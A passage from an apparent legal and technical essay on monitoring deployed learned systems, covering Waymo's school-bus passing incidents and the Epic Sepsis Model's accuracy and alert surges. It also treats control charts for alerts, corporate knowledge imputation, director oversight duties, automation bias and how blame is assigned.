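A deployer can often add a restriction that the developer left out. A fleet owner can choose its routes, and a hospital can turn off an alarm in wards whose patients fall outside its intended group. The clinicians interviewed by Mingels and colleagues fairly objected that rigid age limits sometimes exclude the wrong patient. A hospital could address this by letting a senior doctor override the limit and recording the reason. Emailing nurses a reminder of the limit would be easier, but after Benavides a hospital would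 be unwise to assume that a reminder is enough.

### Rare failures in a large fleet

A failure that hardly any driver will ever meet can be close to certain across a fleet. If a system fails r times per mile on average and the fleet drives m miles, the expected number of failures is

r × m.

A failure that is rare per mile can still be foreseeable to a fleet's owner. If a system averages one failure per million miles, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year can expect one about every 83 years, while a fleet that drives ten million miles can expect ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that the fleet will have none is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

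This does not settle whether the owner was careless. Human drivers also make mistakes, and a fleet with ten failures may be much safer than the drivers it replaces. The owner also cannot choose a particular precaution from an overall failure figure alone, and has to know, or be able to find out, what kind of situation causes the failures.

Averages per mile can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose that once every 5,000 miles, a robotaxi encounters a school bus stopped for children, and that it illegally passes one in 200 of these buses. It would average one failure per million miles, but a robotaxi that met a stopped bus on the same street every school day would illegally pass it about once a year.

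Waymo, which develops its own driving system, has had this kind of trouble with school buses. Its robotaxi fleet passed 100 million driverless miles in 2025. In September of that year, a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases since the start of the school year in which Waymo cars illegally passed its buses. At least five happened after Waymo told the district it had updated the software. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo declined.

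Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to correct the software. The district reported more cases after the recall, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. None of the reported cases in Austin injured anyone.

Waymo could have foreseen the situation before the first incident, since every American driver has to learn the rule about school buses. After the Atlanta video, it also knew that its own cars sometimes broke the rule, and after the Austin reports it knew where and at what time of day. An update may have been a reasonable first response, but when cars passed more buses after the update, Waymo had reason to doubt the fix. Keeping its cars away from school buses at those hours would have protected children while engineers found out why the update had not worked.

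A company needs many cases to show that such a repair has worked. By the rule of thumb for rare failures, Waymo would need about 600 encounters without a mistake to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 200. If each car met a stopped bus once every 5,000 miles, that would take three million miles of ordinary driving. The company could collect them much sooner, and without risk to children, by parking a school bus on a test track.

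## Warning signs after deployment: the hospital sepsis alerts

Waymo learned of its school bus problem from a video and a school district, because anyone can see a car pass a stopped bus. Mistakes by a hospital model are harder to notice. If a patient develops sepsis and no alert sounds, the case looks like any other that doctors recognised late. Researchers have examined this problem most closely in the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals have used to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to infection damages its organs.

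### A supplier's figures and a hospital's own

Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of hospital record software, released the model in 2018 after developing and testing it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model uses the patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. The University of Michigan's hospital chose 6, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8.

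*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the Michigan hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it issued alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

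Michigan's patients were not in the training data, so distribution shift is an obvious possible cause of the tool's lower accuracy there. But Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic was not wrong in its analysis but had used an imprecise definition (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

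*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) shows how much such choices matter. The study covered 77,582 stays at the same hospital from October 2018 to December 2020. It kept the model and the definition of sepsis the same and changed only which scores it counted.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were correct |
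|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before both the criteria and the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Distribution shift cannot explain these differences, because the hospital and the period are the same in every row. The last row matters most to a nurse, who gains little from a warning about a patient doctors are already treating. An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. Patients developed sepsis in 4.9% of the stays, so alerts on randomly chosen patients would have been correct about 5% of the time.

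In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. The model takes antibiotics as an input, so it may partly have learned to detect that a doctor was already worried, much as the district hospital's alarm relied on order times. Some of the fall occurred because there is less information about a patient early in a stay. A basic model that ignored doctors' orders also got worse, from 0.60 to 0.51.

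According to Healthcare IT News, Epic said in response to the 2021 study that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false positives. A higher threshold would also miss more patients with sepsis, and it would not change the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

Differences between hospitals probably explain part of the gap too. A 2023 study of nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. But nobody can tell from the 0.63 alone how much of the gap came from Michigan's patients and how much from the definition.

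### April 2020

Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, before it published any of these results. Its nurses had reported more alerts than they could handle, and the hospital had admitted its first patient with COVID-19 three to four weeks earlier.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later checked the nurses' impression in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. They collected scores from four health systems, including Michigan's, from November 2019 to April 2020 and lined them up by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case. They used a threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day. Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients, but alerts per day rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

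The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of their healthier patients, but this cannot explain the whole rise. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would give a rate of only 14%. The other 410 alerts must have come from new, sicker patients or from a change in how the model responded to patients.

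Accounts of what went wrong differ. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, which Singh co-wrote as chair of Michigan's AI committee, calls the alerts "spurious", but the 24-hospital study did not measure their accuracy. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, despite the large difference in alerts. The pandemic clearly changed how often the model alerted, but it may not have made the alerts less accurate.

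The hospital still had good reason to act, because even correct alerts can overwhelm a short-staffed ward. Hospitals had also designed their response to sepsis mainly for bacterial infections, so a nurse who answers a correct alert by starting the usual steps towards antibiotics may do little for a patient with a virus.

### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had adjusted it first. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. The second version's AUROC fell only slightly when the researchers excluded scores from after doctors appeared to suspect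 sepsis.

False alerts remained common. At a threshold set to catch 60% of patients with sepsis, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had it. Michigan had the lowest AUROC and the lowest share of correct alerts. The researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on scores that early. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of the patients with sepsis, whom the model could not have helped.

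Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version without local adjustment at three Massachusetts hospitals. When they used one score per stay, as most studies do, the AUROC was 0.86. When they assessed every hour whether the model's recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every correct one. The hourly assessment is closer to what nurses experience, because they do not know in advance which alert will matter.

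A hospital that wants to know whether its model is getting worse must measure the model's performance the same way each time. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same scores and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. A hospital that switched definitions could see measured accuracy rise or fall sharply even though neither the model nor the patients had changed.

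### Inputs, alerts and outcomes

Hospitals usually start by monitoring the inputs, because they can check them the same day. A simple program can count missing values, look for impossible ones and compare this week's averages with last year's. At the district hospital, a chart of laboratory order times would have shown every order arriving in the morning.

Some changes are known in advance. Finlayson and colleagues want a hospital's IT department to flag every change that could affect a model's data, such as a new version of the record software. Their example is a more sensitive blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. After a laboratory adopts it, a detectable level no longer means what it used to, so a model trained on the old test may make errors on the new results. Changes in people's behavior can also affect the inputs, as when a celebrity announces a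 diagnosis and patients with mild symptoms or none come in for tests.

Counting alerts is just as quick, and it reflects the combined effect of all the inputs. But checking whether the alerts are correct requires outcomes, which take longer to collect. Half of the patients with sepsis in the study by Kamran and colleagues were still in hospital 11 days after admission. Michigan had roughly 140 stays with sepsis a month, so it would have needed about three weeks to collect 100 cases, and longer to learn how they ended. A smaller hospital might need a year to collect that many.

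Treatment can also distort the recorded outcomes, so that a model's measured sensitivity falls as nurses prevent more of the cases it flags. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis if nurses received no alerts, and the model flags 60 of them. Nurses respond quickly and prevent sepsis in 20 of those 60. The records now show 80 patients with sepsis, of whom the model flagged 40, so its measured sensitivity is 50% instead of 60%.

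Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. One common definition of sepsis requires doctors to take a culture and give antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both for a patient who would otherwise not have met the definition, and the alert then counts as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. As a partial check, they compared the rate of recorded sepsis before and after the new model arrived and found no significant change.

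A silent run, in which the alerts are hidden from staff, avoids both distortions. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently at nine hospitals for about 24 weeks, calculated its accuracy every week and found no decline. But once staff depend on the alerts, hiding them may put patients at risk. A hospital can still compare scores calculated before any treatment with later outcomes, and have doctors review a sample of patients with and without alerts.

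### A control chart for alerts

Since outcomes arrive late, the number of alerts is often the first figure to show a change. It varies from day to day, so the hospital needs a way to tell ordinary variation from a real change. Factories have long used control charts for this. A control chart plots a figure over time between limits that it should rarely cross if nothing has changed.

Suppose a hospital has 500 patients a day and 9% of them normally set off an alert. It should expect 45 alerts a day. If patients are independent of one another, the standard deviation of the daily number is

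√(500 × 0.09 × 0.91) ≈ 6.4.

The usual limits are three standard deviations either side of the expected number, here about 26 and 64 alerts a day. The hospital should investigate any day with more than 64, which would happen by chance only about once every year and a half. Fewer than 26 is also a reason to investigate, because a broken data connection can stop a model from sending alerts.

Real patients are not fully independent, since someone who sets off an alert today may well set off another tomorrow. The hospital should therefore test the limits against its past records and widen them if ordinary days fall outside them too often.

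The limits must also change with the number of patients. The table applies the weekly figures from the 24-hospital study to a hospital that starts with 500 patients.

| Week beginning | Patients per day | Alerts per day | Upper limit for that many patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first COVID-19 case | 500 | 47 | 64 |
| 7 days after | 423 | 45 | 56 |
| 14 days after | 338 | 51 | 46 |
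| 21 days after | 327 | 67 | 45 |
| 28 days after | 319 | 73 | 44 |

A hospital that adjusted its limit for the number of patients would have had a signal in the third week, when the number of alerts was only slightly above normal but far too high for so few patients. A fixed limit of 64 would have given a signal a week later, at about the time Michigan acted on its nurses' complaints. An adjusted limit might therefore have let Michigan act about a week earlier, assuming its own figures were close to the average.

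A signal on this chart means that something has changed, but it doesn't prove that the model has become less accurate. As at the district hospital, the same number of alerts can come with very different accuracy. If alerts rise from 45 to 68 and correct alerts rise from 9 to 14, about one in five is still correct, but if correct alerts fall to 4, only one in 17 is.

Accuracy can also fall sharply while the chart stays flat, for example if a new treatment prevents sepsis in patients whose readings still set off alerts. The hospital therefore also needs to check outcomes regularly, even if the results arrive weeks late.

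### When a signal amounts to notice

Strugar's test for notice is whether information is alarming enough to justify further inquiry. Most of these signals would meet that test well before a hospital could prove that its model was failing.

| Signal | What it gives notice of | Reasonable first step |
|---|---|---|
| One nurse doubts one alert | Very little | Record it and look for similar reports |
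| Nurses on several wards report a surge of false alerts | A possible loss of accuracy | Review recent alerts within days |
| The laboratory plans to change a test that the model uses | Possibly faulty inputs from a known date | Try the model on the new results beforehand |
| The alert rate stays above its limit | A change in the patients or the data | Check the data, then review a sample of alerts |
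| A published study finds the same model weak elsewhere | Possibly poor accuracy here too | Measure accuracy locally |
| Local outcomes show that accuracy has fallen | The failure itself | Restrict, recalibrate or withdraw the model |

A single nurse's doubt may be mistaken, because the model is meant to flag some patients whom staff would miss. Several similar doubts in one week are much stronger evidence, but the hospital can connect them only if staff report them to the same place. Finlayson and colleagues recommend making it easy for clinicians to report concerns and telling them what was done in response. A nurse who hears nothing back after reporting two bad alerts may not report a third.

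The problem in the fifth row has affected many hospitals. After the 2021 study, anyone running the first version could have read that it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis at a leading hospital. Yet Epic told Wong, Currey and colleagues that more than 100 organisations were still using that version in August 2025. Michigan used it for years, resuming the alerts at some point after the pause and keeping the first version until the second replaced it in November 2024.

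Some of these hospitals may have had good reason to keep the first version, which reached an AUROC of 0.84 at one of the four health systems. But a hospital can rely on such a result only if it measured its own AUROC. A hospital that still had not done so four years after a published warning about the product would find it hard to explain why.

### Investigate, restrict, recalibrate or withdraw

An investigation should begin by checking the data, because a faulty connection is quick to find and repair. If the data are sound, doctors can review about 200 recent alerts to estimate what share were correct. They should also review some patients who had no alert, since the alerts alone cannot show which patients the model missed.

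The hospital may have to act before it knows whether sensitivity has fallen. Waiting for proof would have taken Michigan about a month, while it collected the cases and their outcomes, and the nurses would have had to answer the extra alerts throughout.

One temporary measure is to restrict the model, for example by turning it off on the wards where patients have changed most or by sending alerts to a small team instead of every nurse. Another is to silence repeated alerts for the same patient, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the hourly AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alert often silenced a later one that would have been correct.

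Recalibration changes the meaning of the scores or the threshold for an alert. It works when the model still ranks patients well but its scores have become too high or too low overall. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the threshold needed to catch 60% of patients with sepsis was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients with sepsis. Recalibration cannot fix a model that ranks patients no better than chance. Such a model needs retraining on data from the new conditions, or the hospital should withdraw it.

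A hospital can turn off alerts more safely if it knows what it would lose. In the 2021 study, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about four a week. An alert might have helped these patients, but to reach them staff would have had to respond to alerts in 6,971 stays, or 38 stays for each such patient. Pausing the alerts for a few weeks therefore gave up a small possible benefit and freed a lot of nursing time during an emergency. With a better model, the balance could easily be different, and the hospital might need extra bedside checks while the alerts were off.

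There is little evidence that the alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that Epic's model improved outcomes. It found that patients' odds of dying from sepsis were 44% lower after the alerts began than before. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who were paying more attention to sepsis may have recorded more mild cases. That would lower the death rate even if treatment did not improve.

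### How many hospitals monitor their models

The 79% figure from Chang and colleagues' survey includes hospitals that had checked only some of their models after installation, and stricter counts are lower. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that in 2024, 58.1% of hospitals using machine learning evaluated and monitored it after installation, and that 70.7% had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 62.6% in 2023.

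These figures do not show how good the monitoring is. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, hospitals in the national survey report what proportion of their models have had such checks. A hospital that checks its alarm once a year could therefore give the same answer as one that checks it every day.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 70% of hospitals used AI to predict risks for inpatients in 2025. Large, urban and system-affiliated hospitals were more likely to test models on their own data, according to *Predictive AI adoption climbs as hospitals tighten governance*. Small independent hospitals are therefore the least likely to discover that a model fails on their patients.

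Counting alerts each day takes very little work, even at a small hospital, because the hospital already stores the alerts and a spreadsheet can calculate the limits. Measuring outcomes takes more work, so a small hospital could reasonably do it less often or share the task with other hospitals that use the same model.

### The incentive not to look

Hospital lawyers might object that monitoring puts the hospitals that do it at a legal disadvantage. If a hospital keeps charts, an injured patient's lawyer can show a jury every one that crossed its limit. Michigan measured and published its model's weaknesses, while hospitals that never checked had no such findings to publish.

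False signals make this worse. A hospital with 20 models and three charts for each has 60 charts. If each chart crosses its upper limit by chance once every 18 months, the hospital gets a false signal about every nine days. After an accident, a lawyer can point to a false signal that happened to come a week earlier and ask why nobody switched the model off.

The strength of the objection depends on the legal standard. Suppose a faulty alarm injures five patients a year. A hospital that monitors the alarm finds the fault after three months, when on average 1.25 patients have been injured. Its records give each of them an 80% chance of winning a lawsuit, so it can expect to lose one case. A hospital that does not monitor injures all five over the year. If the standard is what a hospital should have known, each of those patients might have a 30% chance of winning, and the hospital can expect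 to lose 1.5 cases. Monitoring then reduces the number of cases a hospital can expect to lose, although each claim is easier to prove. If the law instead requires that a warning actually reached the hospital, each patient's chance might be only 10%. The hospital that does not monitor could then expect to lose 0.5 cases, half as many as the one that monitors, while injuring four times as many patients.

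These chances are invented, but they show why a test based only on notice is a poor fit for monitoring. The first comparison should usually be closer to American hospitals' position because, as in The T.J. Hooper, arranging to receive no warnings can be negligent. A court can strengthen the incentive to monitor by treating a lack of basic monitoring as evidence of carelessness and a documented, reasonable response to a signal as evidence of care.

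The law also offers hospitals some protection. In American federal courts, a patient generally cannot prove negligence by pointing to precautions the hospital took after the injury, such as switching off an alarm. A 2005 federal law keeps some safety analyses out of most lawsuits if hospitals prepare them for a recognised patient safety organisation, but it does not cover patients' medical records.

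A hospital can deal with most false signals by following a rule set in advance. The rule might require staff to check the data the same day, review 30 alerts if the signal lasts three days, and record the result. If an accident happened a week later, the records could show a jury that the hospital had investigated the signal and had a sensible reason to leave the alarm on. The records would be far more damaging if the hospital had seen the same signal for months and done nothing.

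## Who in an organisation must know

When the number of alerts on a ward crosses its limit, an analyst sees it. The hospital is a legal body, so a court that asks what the hospital knew must start with what its staff knew. This is easy to establish if one person saw the signal, understood it and could switch the alerts off. More often, one employee has the chart, another knows why the number rose, and the manager with the authority to act has heard from neither.

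### When an employee's knowledge counts as the hospital's

The basic rule is called imputation. *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) explains that the law treats an organisation as knowing what an employee knows if the fact matters both to the employee's duties and to the organisation's legal position towards outsiders. Employees ordinarily have a duty to pass such facts on, but the rule applies whether or not they do. DeMott justifies this by pointing out that people keep quiet when they think their employer would rather not hear bad news, and that an outsider could seldom prove that employer and employee had such an understanding.

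If an analyst at the district hospital works out that six alarms in seven are false but tells nobody because her manager championed the purchase, the hospital still counts as knowing it. The rule also covers facts an employee has reason to know. In one of DeMott's examples, an estate agent notices piles of sawdust around a building's foundations, recognises them as a sign of termites and does not check further. Her client counts as having reason to know about the termites.

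Most American courts do not ask where the employee learned the fact. If the analyst discovered in her last job that the alarm relies on order times, and still remembers it, her new employer counts as knowing it. The exception is information she must keep confidential, which could easily include what a vendor told her previous hospital. English courts have been less willing to treat an employer as knowing what an employee learned elsewhere. In an 1884 case, a company secretary learned at a family funeral of a claim on the company's shares, and the court refused to treat the company as knowing about it.

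Courts generally do not impute managers' knowledge to their subordinates. If managers have read a damning audit of an alarm and kept it to themselves, a nurse who trusts the alarm does not count as knowing what the audit found.

Imputation often matters less in an ordinary negligence claim than where the law requires knowledge itself, as it does for fraud and many crimes. An employer usually has to pay for harm its employees carelessly cause at work, even if no manager knew about it. If the hospital had a duty to test the alarm and gave the job to someone who never did it, the hospital has failed in that duty, whatever anyone knew.

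### Adding fragments together

At the district hospital, the laboratory manager knows that the software records every order as a morning one, and an analyst knows that the alarm uses order times. Neither is aware of the other's fact, and only someone who knew both could have predicted that the alarm would miss patients. It is unclear whether the hospital, as an organisation, knew about the problem.

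Simple imputation, which charges a company with what each of its agents knows, would let companies avoid knowledge by dividing it among employees. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* traces this gap to a 1909 Supreme Court ruling. Under that ruling, managers could keep employees in separate units so that none of them had the full picture. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, closed the gap in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. On 31 occasions, a regular customer withdrew more than that in one visit by using several cheques that were each below the limit, and the bank did not report any of the withdrawals on time. The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew one part of the reporting rule, "the bank knows them all". The appeals court called this instruction necessary because large companies split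 their work into small parts.

The D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to extend the idea to fraud against the government. SAIC, a contractor, advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive material and certified that it had no conflicts of interest, while also working for companies in that business. The trial judge told the jury to combine what all the employees knew into "one collective pool of information". The jury found against SAIC, which faced about $6.5 million in tripled damages and penalties. The appeals court ordered a new trial on the fraud claims because the instruction allowed a jury to find that SAIC acted knowingly even if no employee knew about both the certification and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts.

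The two rulings differ less than they seem to. In the bank's case the government also had evidence that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report one because the man was "a good customer". Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, conclude that courts disagree about pooling employees' knowledge but have mostly refused to combine several employees' innocent states of mind into a guilty intention. When prosecutors charged the utility PG&E with pipeline safety offences, the judge let the indictment stand although the grand jury had heard a collective theory. At trial, however, he told the jurors they could find that PG&E had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had.

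Pooling everything employees know also invites hindsight. A hospital with 2,000 employees has almost two million pairs of employees, and after a death an expert can probably find some pair whose facts would have predicted it. A fairer test would be whether somebody should have had the job of putting these two facts together. Somebody probably should have for the order times, because the hospital could have sent the laboratory the alarm's list of inputs and asked how it recorded each one. The dead woman's family could argue this in negligence without claiming that the hospital "knew" anything.

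### Wilful blindness

Judges have little sympathy for a person who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it. In Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The court distinguished this from recklessness and negligence, which do not require both. English judges speak of "blind-eye knowledge", a phrase DeMott traces to cases about shipowners who suspected that a vessel was unseaworthy and chose not to inquire.

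A hospital manager who sees poor results in the first week of a silent test, and cancels the test to prevent a final report, fits the American definition well. A manager who never thought of testing does not, because he neither suspected a problem nor avoided evidence of one, though he may still have been negligent.

An organisation can be at fault for not knowing something even if no one person chose ignorance. In the bank's case, the jury could find wilfulness if the failure to report resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference", and the judge told it to look at how the bank had trained and checked its staff and responded to information. The D.C. Circuit likewise accepted that if a contractor's structure kept it from learning that its claims were false, this may help to prove deliberate ignorance or recklessness. This approach handles divided knowledge better than pooling it does,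 because it puts the blame on the decision to keep people apart. A hospital that forbids its analysts to contact the wards has made such a decision, so its defence is much weaker than that of a hospital whose laboratory and analysts simply never met.

### What company directors must arrange to hear

American company law has a detailed version of the duty to arrange for problems to be reported. It began with Caremark, a health-care company whose employees had paid doctors for referring patients. The payments eventually cost the company about $250 million. In 1996 a court in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, said that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has an adequate system for reporting such problems to them. Under later cases, directors breach this duty if they set up no reporting system or consciously fail to monitor the one they have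 set up.

In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the rule to Blue Bell, a company that made little besides ice cream. It had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, no board committee dealt with food safety, the board had no regular time to discuss it, and managers had no procedure for reporting on it. Managers had received worrying reports before the deaths but passed on only some favourable information to the board. The directors replied that the company had safety manuals, commissioned audits and underwent government inspections. The court thought these showed only that managers were following standard rules, and let the shareholders' claim go ahead.

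Two years later, the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) applied the same reasoning to aircraft. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The court held that shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of failure. In the words JD Supra quotes, the board had failed "to establish a reporting system for airplane safety" and had turned "a blind eye to a red flag", which was the first crash.

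For distribution shift, the reporting half would start with a list of the learned systems whose failure could kill someone. A hospital with 20 models might have three of these, and its board could leave the rest to managers. Twice a year the board would hear whether anyone had tested each of the three on local patients, what share of alerts had been correct since the last report, and which changes to laboratories or record systems were coming. A board that heard only the developer's AUROC would be much like Blue Bell's directors, who received only the good news. Citing a regulator's clearance would not help the board much either, for the reason the court gave about food inspections.

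The other half would apply once a warning reached the board, such as a fall in local accuracy or a death after the alarm failed to sound. Directors must then ask who is investigating, whether staff should restrict the alarm in the meantime and when the board will hear the result, though they do not have to work out what went wrong with the model themselves. If they hear at four meetings in a row that the vendor is looking into it, and ask nothing, a court might infer that they were consciously ignoring the problem. Weil Gotshal (2021), a law firm, stresses that boards should document their oversight of product safety, since shareholders can demand the company's records before they sue.

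This duty goes further than the Čelebići test, under which a colonel who arranges no reports can escape blame. But it is easy to satisfy, because the shareholders have to prove bad faith. Delaware courts dismissed a claim against the directors of a bank that had paid $50 million over reporting failures, and another against General Motors' directors after defective cars had killed customers. Both companies had reporting systems, and showing that the systems had worked badly was not enough to prove bad faith. A hospital board that receives an inadequate report on its alarms once a year would probably be safe from such a claim.

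Directors also owe the duty to the company, not to the people its products injure. Shareholders sued on Boeing's behalf, so the $237.5 million settlement reported by JD Supra was for Boeing, and the families of the dead had to bring their own claims. Most American hospitals have no shareholders. A patient could still use the two halves of the duty to describe what a careful hospital does, and would then have to prove only a lack of reasonable care.

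### Dividing the knowledge by role

Expecting the same knowledge of everyone in an organisation would be unfair, because whether a person can fairly be blamed for not knowing something depends on what they can see in their job. Article 28 of the Rome Statute also sets different tests for military commanders and civilian superiors.

| Role | Can know | Must pass on | May rely on others for |
|---|---|---|---|
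| Buyer | What the developer disclosed or withheld, and the intended conditions | All of this to the evaluator, including the list of inputs | Whether the system works locally |
| Technical evaluator | Local accuracy, and differences in patients, equipment and records | Results, their margins of error and what nobody tested | The developer's account of its data, and notice of planned changes |
| Senior manager | Which systems are in use, who checked them and what they found | Limits on use to operators, and serious warnings to the board | The statistics |
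| Operator | Outputs that clash with the case at hand, and how colleagues really use the system | Suspicious cases and workarounds | Overall accuracy, and whether the system suits the setting |

The third column matters most, because a hospital can employ four competent people and still fail if they don't tell each other what they know. In the case of the order times, the evaluator has a good excuse if the buyer never passed on the list of inputs. If she had the list but asked nobody about it, the manager who relied on her report has a good excuse.

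Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on experts chosen with reasonable care, and a similar condition on reliance makes sense for every row of the table. A senior manager does not need to repeat the evaluator's calculations, but he should know whether she has the skill and the data to do them, and whether she could report a bad result without harming her career. He also cannot keep relying on a favourable report after three wards have complained.

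Small deployers will have to combine the roles. At a clinic, one doctor may buy the alarm, judge it and use it, and nobody will be free to check her work. She can rely on an outside evaluator, perhaps one shared with other clinics, but she still has to tell the evaluator how her clinic differs.

### Automation bias

Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, suggest that nurses and doctors would often fail to catch the model's mistakes, even if a manager added that duty to the operator's row.

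Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised experiment in JAMA in December 2023. They recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from American hospitals and showed them descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The participants had to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without help they were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Advice from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. Half of the participants also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, which should have exposed the bias. The biased advice still lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points, and the small difference between the groups could have been due to chance.

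These were written cases, so the participants could not examine a patient or ask a colleague, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. Clinicians on a ward have more information but less time. The experiment still resembles a distribution shift, because the biased models failed systematically on one kind of patient. By its figures, the advice lowers average accuracy once more than about one case in five is of the kind the model gets wrong (2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) ≈ 0.20). The evaluator can tell whether a ward has passed that point if she has collected enough outcomes, but an operator cannot tell from a single case.

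Experience with a good system may make the problem worse, because staff who trust it may miss the errors a shift introduces. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) repeats a stronger argument by John Zerilli and colleagues, that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it. Taken literally, this is usually wrong. Suppose a poor model errs in 100 of 1,000 cases and wary staff catch 60 of the errors, so 40 get through. A good model errs in 10 cases and trusting staff catch only one, so 9 get through. Patients are much safer with the good model as long as it stays good. But if a shift raises its errors to 100 and staff still catch only one in ten, 90 get through, more than twice as many as with the poor model.

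The hospital has to tell operators when conditions change, because their habits will be slow to adjust. It would also be unfair to call a nurse careless for not overriding the alarm if she had learned from experience to trust it and nobody had warned her that it was no longer reliable.

### Blame and the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that such people tend to get the blame for systems over which they had little control. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that they protect the technology and the company behind it.

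One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing coolant. A light on the control panel led the operators to believe the valve was shut, but the light showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, who had made serious mistakes, but other people had chosen what the panel would show.

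The Tempe crash also fits her argument, since prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber. Elish relies on a few detailed histories, though, which show that blame can fall on the nearest human but not how often it does. Juries sometimes blame the company. The Florida jury assigned a third of the fault to Tesla, and the Boston jury acquitted two head tellers and convicted only the bank.

Prosecution policy may now push the other way. Nyquist and colleagues report that senior officials at the US Justice Department said in December 2025 that prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution with a company only if they could also charge an individual. The policy has a fair purpose, since it protects companies from being convicted on pieces of knowledge scattered among their staff. But when a learned system fails, those pieces may be the only knowledge anyone had, and the individual whose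 conduct is easiest to prove will often be the person who was operating the system.

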